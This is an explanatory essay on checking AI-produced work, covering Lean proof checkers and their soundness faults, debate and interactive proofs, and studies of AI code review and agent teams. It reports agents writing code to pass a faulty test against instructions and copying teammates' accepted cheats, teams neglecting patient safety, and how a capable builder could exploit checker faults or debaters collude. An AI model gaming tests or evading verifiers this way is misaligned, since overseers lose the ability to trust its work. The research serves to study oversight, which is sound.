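Other rules let the kernel replace a term with its definition, or prove something for every whole number by proving it for 0 and showing that each case implies the next. Ordinary Lean proofs also use up to three standard axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof.

Checking a proof this way doesn't require understanding why it works. The hard part of finding a proof is choosing among endlessly many permitted steps, and the builder has already done that. The kernel applies the same rules whether the builder is a mathematician, a search program or an AI system far more capable than any mathematician.

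The check can still be long. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof says he ran out of memory and could check it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A builder can also mislead people without fooling the kernel. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the result to be proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends checking that the proof uses only the standard axioms and that Lean checked the file containing the main theorem.

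*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends a stricter procedure for proofs whose builder may be trying to cheat, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. The verifier writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then runs the builder's code in a sandbox, where it can't interfere with the rest of the computer, and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, comparator has the kernel check the proof, along with a second checker if the verifier wants one, and tests whether the proved statement matches the verifier's. The builder never controls the specification or the checking tools.

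### Faults in the kernel

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a fault that makes a proof checker accept a proof of a contradiction can make it accept a "proof" of any statement. Few such faults were found in Lean until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the fault did not affect anyone using comparator.

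On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker written independently by someone else in another programming language.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of nested definition, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar used a week-old copy with an unrelated fault that made it accept that particular expression. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.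 Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. De Moura answers that independent checking still works, since fooling both programs took two different faults and the current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. This is reassuring about accidents but less so about sabotage, because a capable builder can read the code of both checkers, look for a fault in each and write a proof that exploits both. Kumar's proof exploited a fault in each checker, though he believes the timing of the nanoda fix was a coincidence.

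Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, but a fault in the kernel could matter here only if it happened to let through a false proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have faults, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, and users can run both versions. The translation comes with a proof that it follows the same method as the original.

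In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche, one of these checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Not every AI result needs a program like Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn each point into another by polynomial formulas, which use only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture said, some other polynomial map must undo the first one. In July Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable:

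F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra to confirm. But the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two places. A patient person who knows school algebra could check both points by hand. For the first, x and y are zero, so the first formula reduces to z and the others equal zero.

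In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". He also explained why a blind search would be unlikely to find it. For a map this complicated, making the determinant constant could require 1,329 cancellations, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in Isabelle, the proof assistant Paulson created, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

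The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much harder for people to read. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns on a clock with p hours. The conjecture is that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. OpenAI released its AI's proof, with a Lean version, among hundreds of other results on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, wrote the next day that humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs in the release. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

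So people could be confident that the conjecture was true before any of them knew why. Xena reports that OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers in the same release because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version, so their proofs had not been formally checked.

On 23 November Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI proved it too. The result compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids also differ only in the determinant's minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

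Reading the proof takes deep expertise, but a verifier can check whether the theorem is the right one by reading only its statement. Even that takes some knowledge. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A statement that didn't exclude these systems would be false.

### What a checker cannot judge

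Xena gives a simple example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If a Lean author writes this for "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as grammatical, but nobody will ever prove it.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a builder can prove it. Reservoir, Lean's package site, describes a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to supply an answer and prove that it is true exactly when the hypothesis is. A solver can pass immediately by answering "the Riemann hypothesis", without learning whether it is true, so somebody else has to look at the answer.

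Some gaps are easy to find by comparing the paper with the code. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture about multiplicity in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that Lean code existed could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

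Other statements are too long to check at a glance. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This argument works well for random mistakes, but not for a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

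The Yang–Mills proof is the best-documented case of people checking a statement. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's AI proved that a pure quantum version of it exists as a mathematically well-defined theory in four dimensions. A committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians spent much of November comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

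The committee needed to know exactly what physicists mean by a quantum field theory and how to express it in Lean, but it did not have to be capable of finding the proof. Its members were unusually well prepared. Arthur Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten, and Michael Douglas had spent part of the previous year formalizing in Lean a simpler theory in which particles don't interact. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization of QFT* that this theory satisfies a set of requirements partly named after Jaffe. Few other fields could assemble a panel like this for every important result.

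The same committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker can't detect this, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. Checking credit requires knowing the literature, and sometimes unpublished work. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids in September, the questions about credit concerned unpublished research by outside mathematicians, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

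A Lean proof can use a different argument from the written proof accompanying it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to its written one. An AI system translating a paper into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step so that the kernel accepts the result. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who learns the method from the paper may learn a mistake.

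People also have to decide whether a result matters. Lance Fortnow, one of the two computer scientists who write the Computational Complexity blog, called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in his field, because researchers had long regarded it as a major step towards understanding the limits of computation. He could judge this without reading the proof closely. Moshkovitz, by contrast, studied the Unique Games proof for weeks with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and other colleagues. She identified its new idea, a way of encoding information that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and a few smaller tricks that others might reuse.

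### Is checking easier in general?

Many AI researchers hope to oversee systems more capable than themselves, on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this assumption rests on a biased sample. People base it on a class of problems called NP, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Finding such a group could take impractically long, while checking one only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. But computer scientists define NP as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples don't show that checking is easier in general.

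Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A verifier can run the program and wait, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or run forever.

A good reply to this is that the verifier can require the builder to supply both a program and a proof that it stops. A proof checker can then check the proof. The verifier will reject some programs that do stop because nobody can find the proof, but for most purposes that is acceptable. Lean users do much the same when they refuse to believe an AI's theorem without a formal proof. The reply fails where nobody can write down what the proof should establish.

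Others argue from experience more than from computer science. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it is easier to see who is winning a game than to play well, to compare two phones than to design one, and to review a paper than to write it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote the same year that checking is much easier than building in almost every area of research and development.

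Wentworth had already argued the opposite, using the example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows air from the room outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews, without noticing how much cooling they lose to the leak. Others disputed the size of that loss, but buyers' satisfaction can't settle the question, because they judge only what they can feel. Similarly, Leike's phone buyers can compare the screens but would not notice a security flaw.

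MCAS and the xz backdoor support parts of both views. Questioning MCAS took less skill than writing it, but hiding the backdoor in a test file was far easier than finding it there would have been. Checking seems reliably easier when the verifier has a precise specification and the builder must provide evidence the verifier can test. Without these, a weak verifier can miss faults and also do harm. Some AI reviewers, for example, make a stronger system's code worse.

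### Questioning a stronger party

A verifier can sometimes check a claim by asking questions, even when it couldn't follow a full proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this method, called an interactive proof, in 1985. In a familiar example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the balls differ in colour, the friend can always answer correctly. Otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

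She never sees the colours and only needs to know whether she swapped the balls. As in Freivalds' test, the method works only if the other party can't predict the coin flip. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can use this kind of questioning to check answers to a huge class of problems, including who wins many complicated board games with perfect play. But his method works only when the problem is stated precisely.

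*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, replaces the single party with two AI systems that argue against each other before a human judge. Suppose one system claims that the figures in a 1,024-page ledger add up to $5 million, and the judge has time to add up only one page. The system must split its total into a subtotal for each half of the ledger. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to be split again. After ten rounds, a single page is left for the judge to add up. An honest opponent can expose a false total this way, because the figure claimed for that last page will also be wrong.

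This depends on having an opponent who wants to find the error and is able to. If the two systems collude, or share the same mistake, the judge looks at the wrong page or at none. Another problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020, is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side can locate the flawed step, even if both suspect that the conclusion is false. Later versions of debate try to address this, but they rely on extra assumptions about the arguments.

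Experiments give debate some support. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue over questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In other tasks, they found mixed results when they compared debate with letting the judge answer directly. All these questions had known right answers, so the researchers could score the judges.

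### A task with no clear specification

Suppose a town council asks an AI system to design a good park. Nobody has defined "good", and the residents would disagree about it.

Wentworth's worry applies directly. A designer can easily draw an attractive park whose drains will clog within five years, and a councillor would struggle to notice the problem on the plan. Leike and Christiano could reply that the residents are still better at judging a park than at designing one. Residents can say which of two plans they prefer, someone will notice if there are no toilets, and an engineer can check the drains. Each point is right about different faults, and the council doesn't know which kind the plan contains.

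Before an interactive proof can begin, somebody has to turn part of what people want from the park into an exact claim, such as that the drains can carry 40 millimetres of rain an hour. Given a model of the site, the system could then prove that claim, but people still might not want to sit in the park.

Debate helps more, because the opponent can suggest what to check. If the opponent says the playground is in a flood zone, the council can check the official flood map. But the judge can't settle whether the park should be quiet or lively by checking the sums on a single page, and a debater who knows the councillors' tastes may win by appealing to them. If both systems learned from plans that ignored wheelchair users, both may fail to mention the steps at the entrance.

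## AI agents reviewing AI-written code

A program is easier to check than the plan of a park because people can run it, but harder to check than a formal proof because its specification is often a few sentences that leave many cases open. Coding agents now write a lot of code, and other agents often review it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those who responded, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

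### How one agent checks another

A set of university course slides, UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, describes a typical arrangement:

1. One agent, the builder, changes the code and runs the tests.
2. A script records exactly what changed.
3. A second agent starts a new conversation and reads the recorded change and the rest of the code. It can't edit anything, and returns a numbered list of findings.
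4. The builder answers every finding, either by fixing the problem or by giving evidence that there isn't one.
5. The reviewer checks the answers. After a fixed number of rounds, a person settles whatever is left and decides whether to accept the change.

The example in the slides is a service that stores data for several companies but files it by user number alone, so user 7 at one company can receive data belonging to user 7 at another. The builder fixes this, and the reviewer complains that no test covers two companies with the same user number. The builder disagrees and points to a test that covers this case and fails on the old code. Anyone can run that test instead of trusting either agent.

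A project can separate several things between builder and reviewer:

| What is separate | How | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The reviewer doesn't see the builder's messages | Priming by the builder's explanation |
| Model | A different model reviews the code | Mistakes that one model tends to repeat |
| Developer | Another company trained the reviewer | Mistakes that come from shared training |
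| Tests | The expected results come from somewhere other than the builder | The builder's misreading of the task |
| Authority to merge | The builder can't add its change to the shared code by itself | A builder that accepts its own work |

In same-model review, a fresh copy of the builder's model reads the code, so the builder and reviewer differ only in the conversation they have seen. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer, though such models also share many errors on fixed questions.

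Tests written by the builder are weak evidence that the code is correct. An agent that misreads the library's rule and fines readers on day 14 instead of day 15 will probably also write a test that expects a fine on day 14, and the test will pass. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that an agent's own tests barely lowered its chance of submitting wrong code.

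Some tests depend less on the builder's reading of the task. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes three that the Anthropic team considers worth the effort. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. A property test checks a general rule on many inputs, for example that sorting a list never loses an item. A differential test compares the new program's output with that of another program, so the expected answer doesn't come from the builder.

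### A reviewer that rewrites the program

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether it matters which model writes the code and which reviews it. They used two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 116 medium and hard problems from programming contests. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or an improved version, which hidden tests then marked.

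| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | | |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | | |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

Review helped GPT-5.5's drafts whoever did it, but it never helped Claude's. If a share a of drafts already work, and the reviewer fixes a share f of the failing ones and breaks a share b of the working ones, the pass rate changes by

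(1 − a)f − ab.

As the builder improves, the reviewer has fewer failed drafts to fix and more working drafts to break. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working drafts, or 12% of them. Only ten of Claude's drafts had failed, so GPT-5.5 would have left fewer working programs even if it had fixed all ten.

In this experiment, the reviewer acted as a second builder, and nobody checked its work. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. At IBM, Fagan's inspectors only noted errors and left the coder to correct them. If GPT-5.5 had only reported its doubts, Claude could have disputed them, or somebody could have run both versions. The experiment doesn't show how much this would have helped, because every reviewer had to return a program. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything.

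The experiment also doesn't show whether Claude's review helped because Claude was a different model or because it was a better one. Claude was the stronger programmer, which made it a more useful reviewer. At least one of its fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program. For anyone free to choose between the models, the best option was to have Claude write the program and skip the review. That cost about $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 for a GPT-5.5 draft and a Claude review, and passed slightly more tests.

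### Whether a different model finds different errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied AI reviewers that only reported errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude and three models from other developers then carried out 900 reviews under ten arrangements.

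In the main comparison, a Claude review in a new conversation found 56 of the 150 errors, and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%.

GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using a second model. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

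The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the two reviews would have had about 24 errors in common and found about 96 between them. The actual figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another developer, found 20% to 24% of the errors in an average review, less than the 27% that Claude found in its own work.

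Claude found 28% of the errors in its own work when it reviewed the work in the same conversation and 27% when it did so in a new one, even though a new conversation should prevent the kind of priming common among nurses who double-check medicines. The new conversation also hid the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting a new conversation.

The data have serious problems. Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so the findings may not have been the model's own. The other Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against. Song also excluded 14 failed calls that had been scored as reviews with no findings.

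The program that matched findings to planted errors could count a finding as correct if it named the right line but described a different problem, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also searched for Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. This may have undercounted Claude's findings and exaggerated the benefit of the mixed pair. However, the mixed pair's worst combination of runs found 44.7% of the errors, more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

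### Ten models that could hardly tell right from wrong

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models can decide if a program is right, which is different from finding some errors in it. They asked ten models to accept or reject 2,180 pieces of finished work. Each wrong piece had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

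Seven of the AI reviewers, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Suppose there are 100 wrong programs and 100 correct ones. A lenient reviewer that rejects 10 of the wrong programs and accepts 96 of the correct ones is right 106 times out of 200, or 53%. A strict reviewer that rejects 56 of the wrong programs and accepts 50 of the correct ones is also right 53% of the time. The strict reviewer catches far more of the wrong programs, but only because it rejects about half of all programs, whether they are correct or not.

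The wrong programs were a hard sample because an agent had already submitted each one as finished, so any faults it had noticed and fixed were gone. But a reviewer in ordinary use also sees code that its builder believes is finished.

### What one outside message can do

The programs came from a larger test of what happens when nobody checks an agent's work. Cuadron and Gupta took 280 series of 20 changes from the histories of 140 real Python projects. An agent received the 20 requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and built on the code it had left after the previous request. After each request, they scored the code with hidden tests based on the original developers' own, but did not tell the agent the results.

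Agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the 20-step chains, where completion meant that the final program passed every test. At a 95% success rate per step, about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰) would have no failures, which is close to the 39% in which nothing went wrong at any step. In the other completed chains, later work happened to repair earlier errors.

Mistakes also made later mistakes more likely. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. This was partly because hard requests tend to come together, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' own code. When AI-written code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on it almost as successfully as on human code.

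The researchers then added a very simple verifier. Whenever a submission failed, the agent was told that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke at some point by 3 to 9 points.

For the two models tested, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without explanation. False alarms did little damage if they were rare. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

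The message contained no advice about how to fix the code, so its sender didn't need to be a good programmer. But the sender did need to know that the result was wrong, and in the experiment this knowledge came from hidden tests that most users don't have. A user can get some of it by trying each new feature before asking for the next, much as the court customer checks her statement against what she paid.

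### Reading the same code eight times

Another remedy is to have the reviewer check the code more than once. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested CrossAudit, a system that requires the reviewer to come from a different company than the builder. The main test used 150 correct programs and 110 faulty ones that had passed the tests the builder could see but failed hidden tests.

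One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty program, eight readings would have caught about 60%. They caught half that because they tended to miss the same faulty programs.

One added sentence in the instructions, telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, raised the share of faults caught by 31 percentage points and the share of correct programs flagged by 21.

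Many of the missed faults may not have been visible in the code. The first three families of reviewers missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs in every reading. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the specification didn't determine what the program should do. For example, a specification may call for the largest number in a list without defining what to return for an empty list. A hidden test can require a particular answer, but a reviewer who doesn't know that answer can't tell that the program is wrong. The ratings need confirmation because they came after the main results and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study.

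CrossAudit also runs mechanical checks, which caught different faults from those the AI reviewer caught. One check compared every number in a scientific report with its source file. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. Like an auditor's recalculation of a ledger, the mechanical check can't detect a false number that is recorded consistently.

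### Why the studies seem to disagree

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts, yet the four Claude models that Cuadron and Gupta tested accepted most wrong code. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of faults the reviewers saw. Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's contest drafts before any tests had run, so the drafts still contained the easy mistakes. In the other two studies, the builder's own tests or the visible tests had already filtered out many of these mistakes. Contest problems also tend to have precise specifications.

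Strictness explains some of the rest. A reviewer can catch more faults by flagging more code, so its miss rate means little without its false alarm rate. When Dong replaced the usual reviewer with a stronger model made by the builder's own developer, the share of faults caught over eight readings fell by 26 percentage points, but the stronger model flagged 3.3% of the correct programs, compared with 16.0% for the usual reviewer. When any comment counted as a flag, instead of only comments that the reviewer marked as serious, the stronger model caught 59% of the faults and the usual one 35%, though the stronger model also flagged more of the correct programs.

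The strictness of the GPT models may also help explain why GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse. A reviewer that flags half of all correct programs as wrong does limited harm if it only reports problems, because somebody can dismiss the false alarms. If it also has to produce the final program, it may change code that was already correct. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test GPT-5.5, so this is a guess.

These experiments give some support for combining tests the builder didn't write with a capable reviewer that reports its findings. None of them shows that a reviewer is better simply because it comes from another company.

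### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies use their own models to review their own code. At OpenAI, the model behind the coding agent Codex also reviews its changes, and it can search the whole project and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI chose to miss some faults in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. They judge a comment by its expected value:

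P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes a programmer 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to find later is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A comment that would save only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes just as long.

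Programmers changed the code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on code from its own model. But the comparison covers only comments the reviewer made, so it leaves out any mistakes that Codex made and then missed in review. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in human code. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

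Anthropic's code review tool has several agents look for bugs at once, then has agents verify the findings to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system. The programmer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

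Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true false-alarm rate could be higher, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. Neither company reports what share of problems its reviewer misses in ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation explains that the tool's findings neither approve nor block a change. When the company announced the tool in March 2026, it called approval "still a human call". By the autumn, its Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding agent, was using human reviewers more sparingly. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of that team's code. According to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), the team's stated aim is to use as little human review time as it can without causing more incidents or reverts (changes that programmers have to undo). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered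 Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks and AI review, with human approval that depends on the risk of the change.

An agent may also make the corrections. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that can respond to a reviewer's finding and update the change before the author returns. This cycle can repeat many times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was already there.

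*Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), reports that the number of changes the team merged more than doubled from June to September, while the share that programmers later reverted fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but programmers revert only the changes whose faults they notice. And if the number of merged changes had exactly doubled while the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth.

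paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In his own records, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems. It doesn't show what a second Claude review would have found, and 29 out of 51 is 57%, about as often as the strictest model in Cuadron and Gupta's test rejected correct code. How much the figure shows depends on how many of the 29 bugs were real.

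### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Companies also use teams of agents for large tasks, with each agent building one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

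Single agents mostly put patients first, while teams were more inclined to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most 5 for the weakest two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a model's results on one task didn't predict its results on the other.

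Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. The gap in the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the five models, and it shrank to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This supports the explanation that each agent left the problem to the others, as nurses sometimes do when they share a check.

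The labels behind this evidence may be biased, however. A Claude model labelled the behaviours by reading the agents' records after the researchers had told it how each run ended, though it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. Even reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system didn't consistently close the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

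The safety lead both checks the program and changes it, so this remedy gives up some separation of duties to ensure that someone reviews the whole program. The study tested only Claude models. Its safety score also measures how a team balanced two conflicting goals, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an agent made an error.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents in a team also learn from what their verifier accepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code designed only to pass the faulty test.

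When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when agents had no example to copy, telling them in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

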